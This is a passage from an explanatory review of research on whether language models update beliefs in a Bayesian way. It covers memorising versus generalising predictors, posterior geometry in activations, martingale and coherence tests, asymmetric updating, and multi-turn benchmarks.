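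The researchers compared the transformer with two Bayesian estimators. The first had a prior that covered only the vectors in the training data, and it averaged those vectors, weighting each by how well it explained the pairs so far. The second was ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer when any vector is possible and the prior is Gaussian. With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the first estimator and did badly on new vectors. As the number of training vectors grew, it moved towards ridge regression. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Below it, more training examples per vector moved the model towards the first estimator, and above it, towards ridge regression.

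Ridge regression is slightly worse on the training vectors, so a model that behaves this way doesn't fully minimise its training loss. Raventós and colleagues call such a model non-Bayesian for that reason. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the model is Bayesian with a different prior. They call the estimator limited to the training sources the memorising predictor and the one with the broader prior the generalising predictor.

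In one of their tasks, which is close to the partner case, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and has to forecast the next colour. If the two colours are "right" and "wrong", the generalising predictor makes the Beta(1,1) calculation. The memorising predictor considers only the urns in the training data. Suppose those urns corresponded to partners with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. After a partner got fifty answers wrong in a row, the memorising predictor would still put the probability of a right answer at 0.6, because its hypotheses include no partner less reliable than that. The generalising predictor would put it at about 0.02. Both follow Bayes' rule, but only the generalising predictor could learn how unreliable this partner is.

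To explain which predictor a transformer comes to resemble, Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to training itself. After N steps of training on D sources, they put the log odds of memorising over generalising at

η(N, D) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. The last term is a penalty for how much more complex that predictor is, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the loss term and the model generalises. With a moderate number of sources, the loss term later exceeds the penalty, so the model starts to memorise and loses its ability to generalise. Doubling the number of sources more than doubles the time this takes. With only three fitted parameters per task, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, with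 an R² of 0.97 on regression.

The two groups also disagree about the effect of more training above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues report that it only brings the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many sources, and suggest that the drift may just take extremely long to finish. A language model trained on much of the internet has been trained on text by a huge variety of people, which on either account favours general rules for judging them. But these results come from small models on artificial tasks, and wider networks memorised more, so it's hard to say how much a large language model would memorise.

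### Finding the posterior in the activations

None of this shows that the network represents a posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for one directly (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). They used processes simple enough to compute the exact posterior after every token, then compared it with the activations.

One of these processes has three hidden states, which we can call A, B and C after the letter each one favours. At every step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer sees only the letters and has to infer the current state. If η is the observer's probabilities for the three states and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state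 to another while emitting letter x, Bayes' rule gives

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The numerator moves the old probabilities one step forward and weights each state by how well it explains the new letter. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the results add up to one. From equal probabilities, the updates go as follows:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
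| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The sequences "A, B" and "B, A" contain the same letters but give different posteriors, because the state may have changed between letters. A probe that only picked up letter counts could not tell them apart. The posterior in each row is also a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Longer sequences add more points, which form a fractal.

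Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of such sequences, without ever giving it the posteriors. They recorded its activations, 64 numbers at each position, and fitted a linear regression from these to the three probabilities. The fitted values reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, all the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any activations. The pattern also appeared gradually during training.

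In another process, each group of three bits consists of two random bits and a third that is 1 only if they differ. Different posteriors can then imply the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts further ahead. The transformer represented these posteriors differently, and distances between its representations matched distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The regression had to use all the layers together because no single layer contained the whole pattern. A probe of one layer could therefore miss an estimate of a partner's reliability that is spread across layers.

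Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network computes the posterior, which is puzzling because Bayes' rule updates one token at a time, while attention handles all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds up a separate correction from each earlier token, with older tokens counting for less. For the sequence "A, B", their formula for this sum gives the three states values of 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14. These can't be probabilities, since one is negative, but they rank the states correctly. The part of the layer after attention then turns such sums into something close to the true posterior, so the network approximates the Bayesian answer without updating step by step.

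A conversation usually involves more than one hidden quantity. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, report that transformers represent independent parts of a process in separate subspaces of their activations. Early in training, they tend to do this even when the parts are not independent and separating them makes the forecasts worse. If large models have the same tendency, a model that estimates two conversation partners' reliability separately might be slow to detect that the partners copy each other's mistakes.

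In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (November 2026) extended this work to agents that respond to each other. They trained small transformers on the joint record of two artificial agents, each receiving the other's outputs as inputs. A linear probe recovered the posterior about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent with its value from a different record. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original forecast and the one that Bayes' rule gives for the substituted posterior. The network therefore uses these representations in this case, though the replacement worked poorly in some other processes.

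Researchers can't compute the true posterior for ordinary text, so evidence from language models is less exact. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave short stories to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and asked it after each sentence to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 on each of six emotions. The ratings followed the plot; in one story, for instance, happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. A linear probe used only activations from the story text, before the model had processed any question about emotions, and predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

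This suggests that the model keeps a running assessment as it reads, even when nobody has asked for one. But there is no correct rating to compare it with, so the study can't show that the assessment changes by the right amount. Steering the activations towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and in general the effect on other emotions depended on how closely they were related to the target. Steering a model's estimate of a partner's reliability could similarly change its estimate of the partner's honesty or friendliness.

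### How evidence adds up over many examples

The theory also predicts the shape of a learning curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues consider a model that is choosing between a concept c, such as "someone interested in science", and its opposite. The context contains N examples that all fit c. They write the log odds of c as

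log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the prior log odds, the middle term is the evidence from the examples, and m is the strength of steering towards c. The resulting log odds determine the probability that the model gives the answer that fits c.

Earlier work found that a language model's loss on the nth example in its context roughly follows a power law, exceeding its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−α). Adding up this excess over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so each new example counts for less than the one before. If the examples were independent evidence of equal strength, the middle term would instead grow in proportion to N. Steering changes the prior, so it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the examples are.

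Suppose for illustration that b is −3, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and compare no steering with steering that adds 1 to the log odds:

| Examples | Probability of c, no steering | Probability of c, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Each column forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The probability changes slowly at first, fastest around one half, and slowly again near the top. Steering moves the whole curve to the left, so the model needs four examples instead of nine to reach one half. The log odds rise smoothly throughout, so behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in the evidence.

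The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples. In one set of tasks, a user asked whether the model would say various statements, and the example answers fitted a trait such as an interest in science or music. In another, the researchers switched the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on examples of financial news, and the model had to learn the new ones. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.98 over five personas that the model was initially unlikely to adopt. It was 0.96 for the switched labels and 0.87 for traits such as interest in science, which the model was likely to show from the start. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also followed the formula, but needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

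These fits are close, but they average over 100 random selections of examples, so a single conversation could look much less regular. The examples also all pointed in the same direction. A more demanding test would mix evidence for and against c, as a partner's record of right and wrong answers does, and check whether the log odds go down as well as up. The additive formula also fails under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance.

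Whether the updates are right depends a good deal on α. In the earlier example, each correct answer from a partner added 0.41 to the log odds of "good" over "mediocre", so sixteen in a row should raise the probability of "good" from 0.5 to above 0.99. If the model discounts evidence with α = 0.5 and gives only the first answer its full weight, it reaches about 0.83. Discounting could be sensible when examples are partly redundant, but it would be a mistake for independent answers from an unchanging partner. The S-shaped curve would look much the same despite the mistake.

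### Gradient descent and copying

The main alternatives to the Bayesian account describe specific computations. One proposal is that transformers implicitly carry out gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training, within their activations. In the regression task, starting from w = 0 and taking one gradient step of size s to reduce the squared error on the examples gives w = s × Σ yᵢxᵢ. The forecast for a new input x is then s × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). A simplified attention layer can compute this sum directly, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, because it weights each yᵢ by xᵢ·x and adds the results.

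The result is close to the Bayesian one. Ridge regression estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the examples, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. With a large number n of independent inputs of unit variance, XᵀX is roughly nI, so the estimate is roughly Xᵀy / (n + σ²). A single gradient step of size 1/(n + σ²) gives the same value. In this case, implicit gradient descent computes an approximate posterior mean.

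Another proposal concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came after them. If the phrase "the partner's answer was" has appeared ten times, followed by "correct" eight times and "wrong" twice, a head that attends equally to all ten gives "correct" a probability of 0.8. The Beta(1,1) calculation gives 0.75, and adding 1 to each count would remove the difference. After a single correct answer, pure copying gives 1 and the Bayesian calculation gives 0.67, so short records distinguish the two better than long ones.

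Wurgaft and colleagues sort the literature into work on what a model computes, when it learns to do so, and how the network carries it out, with induction heads in the third group. Working from a theory of optimal prediction, Riechers and colleagues reproduced the sudden drops in training loss that accompany the formation of induction heads. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) describes a forecast as an average of earlier outputs weighted by similarity, and likewise places this account within Xie and colleagues' mixture of hidden Markov models.

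So these accounts mostly describe how a network could carry out something like Bayesian inference. They conflict when each is offered as a complete explanation, because they then predict different behaviour. Pure copying can't use a prior learned in training, such as that recommended experts usually do well. It also doesn't explain why an assistant would stop recommending a partner for harder work after seeing "wrong" several times. A model that does these things must do more than copy words, even if induction heads supply the counts.

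### Sources that react

The derivation applies to a model that predicts text from the same distribution as its training data. Most assistants have had further training that rewards good answers rather than accurate forecasts, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that their forecasts stay calibrated after that. Experiments are needed to find out how closely deployed models follow the rules of probability.

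Xie and colleagues assume that the hidden concept is fixed before the document begins and produces every token the model reads. Conversations also break this assumption, because the model writes some of the text itself. A Bayesian would give the model's own remarks no weight, but training on text alone can teach a model to count them as evidence.

Suppose that in the training transcripts, assistants say "you seem careless" to 10% of good partners and 40% of mediocre ones, because they noticed things that the transcript doesn't record. A model that reads this remark should lower its probability that the partner is good from 0.5 to 0.2. If the model wrote the remark itself, the probability should stay at 0.5. But a model that treats its own words like the words in its training data will still lower it to 0.2.

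The partner also responds to what the model does. For example, a partner may take less care after noticing that the model has stopped checking every answer. Bayes' rule can handle this if the model calculates how likely each answer was given what the partner had just seen. Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers did this for agents that reacted to each other, but the transformers observed from outside and had a full record of what the agents exchanged. When the researchers hid one agent's actions, the exact posterior became harder to represent, requiring about 22 dimensions instead of 8.

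An assistant is one of the agents, and its policy may differ from that of anyone in its training data. If it stops checking its partner's answers after eight good ones, those eight may be a poor guide to the ninth, because the partner was being checked then and no longer is. An opponent in a repeated game may even change strategy because it has worked out what the model predicts.

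## Whether the updates obey the rules of probability

Without knowing the correct posterior, a researcher can still check whether a model's successive estimates of its conversation partner are consistent with each other. The best-known check uses the fact that a Bayesian can expect their estimate to change, but can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

### The martingale property

Let h be the evidence so far and x a possible next observation. Then

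Σₓ P(x | h) × P(θ | h, x) = Σₓ P(θ, x | h)

= P(θ | h)

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second sums over every possible next observation. The left-hand side is the average of the possible future posteriors, weighted by the agent's own forecast of the next observation, and it must equal the present belief. A sequence of beliefs with this property is a martingale.

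For example, if the partner has given eight right answers out of ten, the assistant's Beta(9,3) distribution gives the next answer a 0.75 probability of being right. A right answer would raise the assistant's estimate to 10/13, and a wrong one would lower it to 9/13. The expected estimate after the next answer is therefore 0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75, the same as the current one. If the assistant expected its estimate to fall on average, it should already have a lower estimate. A wrong answer has to move the estimate three times as far as a right one because the assistant thinks a right answer is three times as likely.

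The property doesn't determine how large the updates should be. A model that never changes its estimate has the property, and so does a model that goes from 0.75 to 0.85 after a right answer and to 0.45 after a wrong one, as a Bayesian might after seeing only one or two results.

The average also weights outcomes by the agent's own forecasts, not by their true probabilities. If the partner's true reliability is 0.9, an estimate of 0.75 will tend to rise as the results come in, which is just learning. To test for the property, a researcher therefore has to let the model generate the continuation itself or have some reason to think its forecasts are calibrated.

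### When order matters

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. For a partner of constant reliability, two errors followed by eight right answers are as probable as eight right answers followed by two errors. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite sequence is exchangeable only if it can be modeled as independent draws from a source whose hidden parameter θ has a prior. For such data, an agent whose forecasts ignore order therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over θ.

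Exchangeability also implies a stricter version of the martingale property, in which the forecast for the next observation equals the forecast for every later one. Conversations are rarely exchangeable, because a partner may get tired or learn from corrections, and an answer makes little sense before its question. An assistant that expects its partner to tire might give the eleventh answer a 75% chance of being right and the twentieth a 65% chance. These forecasts break the stricter rule but are still consistent with the rules of probability.

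The original property still applies because the derivation above doesn't require order to be irrelevant. The assistant's present forecast for the twentieth answer must equal the average of the forecasts it would make for that answer after seeing the eleventh. In a conversation, then, a predictable drift in the probability of one fixed proposition is a fault, but sensitivity to order is not a fault by itself.

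### Letting a model continue its own data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024) tested the stricter version on data where order doesn't matter. They showed a model 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then had it generate 25 or 100 more. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the model's forecasts should not change on average as it generates them. They compared two statistics of these continuations with the range that a Bayesian with a Beta(1,1) prior would produce.

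The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Over 25 tosses, most of them stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they left it more often. The models did worse with numbers from a bell curve. When given 100 such numbers and asked for 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. A third test used short descriptions of 80 invented patients, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference in this test too.

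Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. For these models, that is correct if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But they point out that small errors accumulate in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each toss, it will do so in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. The failures on long runs could come either from occasional errors or from a faulty way of updating. These models are also all several generations old.

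*From Drift to Coherence* ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times, adding each answer to the context, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. The average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers compare this to a burn-in phase and suggest that the model's earlier answers come to summarize its own uncertainty.

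Levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The property also doesn't show that a model treats its own answers sensibly. Suppose a model gives options A and B equal probability, and its probability for A rises to 0.67 after it writes "A" and falls to 0.33 after it writes "B". The average is still 0.5, so the property holds, but in each run the model leans towards whichever answer it happened to write first.

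The stable answers weren't necessarily good, either. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its most frequent answer over a long run of repeated answers. Starting the run with five normally sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78% and removed much of the drift. Fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones reduced the drift further, but improved calibration in only some of the tests, so a model can be self-consistent and still overconfident.

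### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction. They measure how much prediction quality the model loses as the divergence, in bits, between the Bayesian forecast and the model's. For data whose order carries no information, they split this loss into the part that would remain if the model's forecasts were averaged over all orders and the additional loss from using a single order.

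After 256 binary observations, the total loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. The forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency that pure copying would give, especially when there were few observations. They matched the Bayesian answer less closely in a regression task, where the smaller model's loss was still 0.131 bits after 100 examples.

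An order effect that loses few bits can still change a decision. Suppose the correct forecast for the partner is 0.75, and a model gives 0.85 when it reads the results in one order and 0.65 when it reads them in another. The average loss is about 0.04 bits, but with the earlier example's threshold of 0.71, the model would accept the answer in the first case and check it in the second. Whether order effects of this size matter depends on how close the estimate is to the point where the best action changes.

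### The size of an update

The martingale property concerns averages. To assess individual updates, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compute

expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

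Under Bayes' rule the two are equal, and the coefficient is their correlation across many combinations of hypotheses and evidence. All the probabilities come from the model, so the coefficient measures whether those probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether the model's assumptions are true.

In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Suppose a model finds that phrase four times as likely from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of Shakespeare. The expected update is log 4, or 1.39. If reading the phrase moves the model's odds on Austen from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69. The model has moved in the right direction but only half as far as its own likelihoods require.

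A correlation can't reveal an error of this kind, because it stays the same when we multiply all the updates by a positive constant. Suppose the assistant gets four pieces of evidence about whether its partner is good or mediocre, with expected updates of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Three models might respond as follows:

| Model | Observed updates | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
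| Too excitable | 4, 2, −2, −4 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Right on average, but erratic | 1, 3, −3, −1 | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The slope is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update, and for a Bayesian it is one. A full check also needs the intercept, because an otherwise Bayesian model that shifted every update by 1 towards "good" would still have a perfect correlation and a slope of one, yet would come to trust any partner who gave it enough uninformative evidence.

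Imran and colleagues tested models from five families on 6,460 combinations. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model in each family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
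| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Larger models were more coherent, but every model updated too little. A model with a slope of 0.46 moves from 50% to 74% on evidence that favours one hypothesis by ten to one, when it should reach 91%. Even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't know why the slopes are so low, though they were lowest for the least likely evidence. Random error in the expected updates may explain part of the shortfall, because it flattens the fitted line.

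They had good reason to prefer a correlation to a measure of error, because vaguer forecasts generally produce smaller errors. For example, a model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero even though it has learned nothing.

The largest of these models has about 15 billion parameters, and none was trained beyond initial text prediction, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The evidence also came in a single sentence, and evidence that arrives turn by turn causes further problems. Sobotka and colleagues have since applied the coefficient to models' verbal reports and probe readings in games, where coherence declines as play continues. They take the likelihoods from the opponent's actual action probabilities, so their version also penalises a model for misunderstanding how the opponent behaves.

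### Learning more from good news

Some departures from Bayes' rule depend on whether the news is good or bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. They described its choices with a standard model from psychology, in which V is the value that the player places on a machine and r is the latest reward:

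V_new = V + α × (r − V)

The learning rate α determines how far V moves towards the reward. The fitted rate was 0.87 when the reward was above V (better than expected) and 0.10 when it was below V (worse than expected).

If an assistant judged partners this way, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an estimate of 0.75 would rise to 0.97 after a right answer but fall only to 0.68 after a wrong one. At 0.75, the assistant should therefore expect its next estimate to average 0.89 rather than 0.75, which violates the martingale property. Over a long record, it would give an estimate of around 0.74 for a partner who was right only a quarter of the time.

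The asymmetry depended on who had chosen the machine. When Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones for the machine it had rejected. When the prompt described the machine as someone else's choice, Claude weighted good and bad outcomes equally. So Claude mainly gave extra weight to outcomes that supported its own decisions, as people did in similar experiments. An assistant might be slower to notice the errors of a partner it picked itself.

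This may not have been a mistake. Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers to earn as much as possible in these tasks, and those transformers developed the same asymmetry while outperforming both Claude and people. A player only needs to know which machine is better, and an exaggerated V can help it stay with a good one. The fitted V summarises choices and may differ from what the model would forecast if asked, so a researcher would have to measure the forecast itself to show that it is too optimistic.

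*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related pattern in written reasoning. A separate model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the reasoning favoured a proposition at each step. The researchers then regressed the change in this rating on its starting value. The slope, which they call the Martingale Score, should be zero if a belief doesn't predict how it will change. A score of 0.1 means that, on average, a belief starting at 0.8 moves upward by 0.06 more per step than one starting at 0.2.

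When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for disputed questions from an online debate forum. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of the model debated the forecasting questions, the score was never reliably different from zero.

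Other explanations are possible. A model may start with cautious wording and end with firmer wording, and the rater may mistake the change of tone for a change of belief. Or, if the first ratings were too cautious, moving further in the same direction would be a correction. The forecasting results count against the second explanation, because higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. For the academic papers, He and colleagues found no such link. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, also received no new evidence as they reasoned, so the study can't show how they would respond to a partner's next error.

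### Does training make models more coherent?

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. It used multiple-choice questions for which every option is correct, so a model couldn't lose points for lacking the skill to solve a problem. Size alone didn't improve consistency on this measure, although Imran and colleagues' results might suggest that larger models will become coherent without special effort. Further training on code and mathematics did improve it but also increased the number of logical failures, so a model can improve on one kind of consistency while getting worse on the other.

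A more direct approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that some of them had helped fine-tune in an earlier project on recommending flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's choices depend on hidden weights for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A program can compute the exact posterior over these weights and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

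The researchers compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, one trained on the user's true choices and the other on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The copy trained on the recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices. The original model was close to chance, which is 33%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy.

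A model can learn more from a program that makes mistakes than from the true choices, because the true choice in an early round depends partly on preferences that the evidence hasn't revealed yet. That makes it partly luck as a training signal, while the program's recommendation reflects what the evidence supports at that point. Given enough data, training on true choices should also lead to the Bayesian forecast, as the derivation from log loss shows. The copy that imitated the program also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the copy trained on true choices.

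Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to recover the program's beliefs about the user from each copy's activations. The probes were more accurate on the copy trained on the program's recommendations than on the copy trained on true choices. To test whether the model used these beliefs, they partly replaced its activations with a pattern typical of users who, for example, care a lot about price. They scored the resulting recommendations against those the program would make with the substituted belief, giving equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. The first copy scored 77% and the second 52%, where 50% is chance. The intervention worked only in the middle layers, although the probes could still recover the beliefs from later ones.

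The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" refers to a further test, in which the researchers had the program choose the best flight using the beliefs that the probes recovered from each model. For the model trained on the program's recommendations, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%. That model was already making nearly the best use of its beliefs, so most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. For the model trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had useful information about the user that it didn't act on. The probes are imperfect, so these figures may understate what the models' beliefs would allow.

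In another experiment, the researchers tested how the model combines evidence by blocking some of the attention paths that carry information between rounds. Agreement fell to 68% when the model could only gather all the evidence at once, and to 56% when it could only pass an estimate from one round to the next. The model therefore seems to depend more on rereading the earlier evidence than on revising a running estimate.

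All of this concerns a single task with fixed preferences, and narrow training can have side effects. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, including on AI safety and their own inner states, while frontier models rarely do. A model trained to update correctly about flights could become less coherent elsewhere, and researchers would have to test for that separately.

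### Whether an incoherent model can have beliefs

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements deviate from probability theory in some of the same systematic ways as people's. When they asked models for the same probability repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

They suggest that incoherent judgements could be compatible with Bayesian inference. According to the Bayesian Sampler theory, people judge a probability by imagining a few cases and then pulling the result towards one half, because a small sample is unreliable. Suppose someone imagines ten cases and adjusts each estimate by adding one case where the event happens and one where it doesn't. If two mutually exclusive events come up once each, the person gives each a probability of 2/12, or 0.17. The person gives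 3/12, or 0.25, to the event that one or the other happens, although the separate judgements add up to 0.33. The judgements are therefore incoherent, even though each is a reasonable estimate from limited information.

So violating the rules of probability doesn't show that a system has no beliefs, unless we are willing to say the same about people. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point about decision makers, who can truly hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent. The definition that Smolin and Wilder quote from two philosophers also allows some incoherence. On that view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it is rational and has them.

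The kind of incoherence probably matters more than whether there is any. If an assistant's estimate of its partner varies between 0.70 and 0.80 when someone rewords the question, but rises and falls with the partner's results, we can reasonably say the assistant has a noisy estimate. If the estimate always moves half as far as it should, the assistant has a sluggish one, and a researcher who knows the ratio can correct for it. But if rewording the question moves the estimate from 0.75 to 0.40, and ten more results hardly move it at all, the wording explains the answers better than any belief about the partner does.

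## What goes wrong when evidence arrives over many turns

A list of ten results is almost entirely evidence about the partner. If the same results come up in a conversation, the context also includes the assistant's own replies, small talk, corrections of earlier statements and other people's opinions about the partner. By the end, the first results may be thousands of words back. A Bayesian would take account of the corrections, give the opinions the weight they deserve and ignore the small talk and the assistant's replies.

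An assistant can appear to fail at this without misjudging the evidence. Suppose it puts its partner's reliability at 0.75, then stops checking the partner's answers after the user complains that the checks take too long. It may have treated the complaint as evidence that the partner is reliable, which would be a bad update. It may still hold the estimate of 0.75 but no longer act on it, in which case it hasn't updated anything. Or it may have worked out that this user minds delays more than errors, which is a good reason to check less even though the partner is no more reliable.

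### Coin tosses in separate messages

The simplest of the four tasks in *BayesBench* uses a coin with an unknown bias. The researchers give a model 100 tosses, one per message, and the model's reply to each is "Noted." When they want an estimate, they give the model the total numbers of heads and tails so far and ask it to predict the next toss by answering A or B. They take the probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate and compare it with the Beta(1,1) calculation. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the right estimate is 76/102, or about 0.75.

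The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Most models' estimates moved in the right direction as the tosses came in, but the smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went most of the way to 0 or 1. Forgetting early tosses can't explain either error, because the last message included the totals.

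The small models' error looks like the sluggish updating that Imran and colleagues measured. The large models' error is harder to interpret. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads. A model trained to give the best answer may therefore put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads, even if it would answer "about 75%" when asked for a percentage. In that case it is giving its best guess, and its estimate of the coin may be fine. The researchers connect the overshoot to earlier findings that training after the text-prediction stage makes models overconfident, but those findings fit both a wrong estimate of the coin and a best guess based on a correct one.

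How the evidence was split into messages also mattered, especially for the smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 0.26 with one toss per message, 0.15 with ten per message and 0.18 with all 100 in one message. The tosses were equivalent, so the evidence can't explain these differences. The researchers attribute the problem to the very short messages rather than to turn-taking itself. The gap between one prompt and many turns shrank as models got larger.

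### From a hidden type to a forecast

In the second task, a model is given 50 film ratings from one viewer. It has to identify which of four types the viewer belongs to and predict their rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14", so the model had to use the pattern of ratings. They measured how far its answers were from the Bayesian ones using total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

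| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The larger models were better at inferring the type, but their forecasts were further from the Bayesian ones. Some distance was unavoidable, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings.

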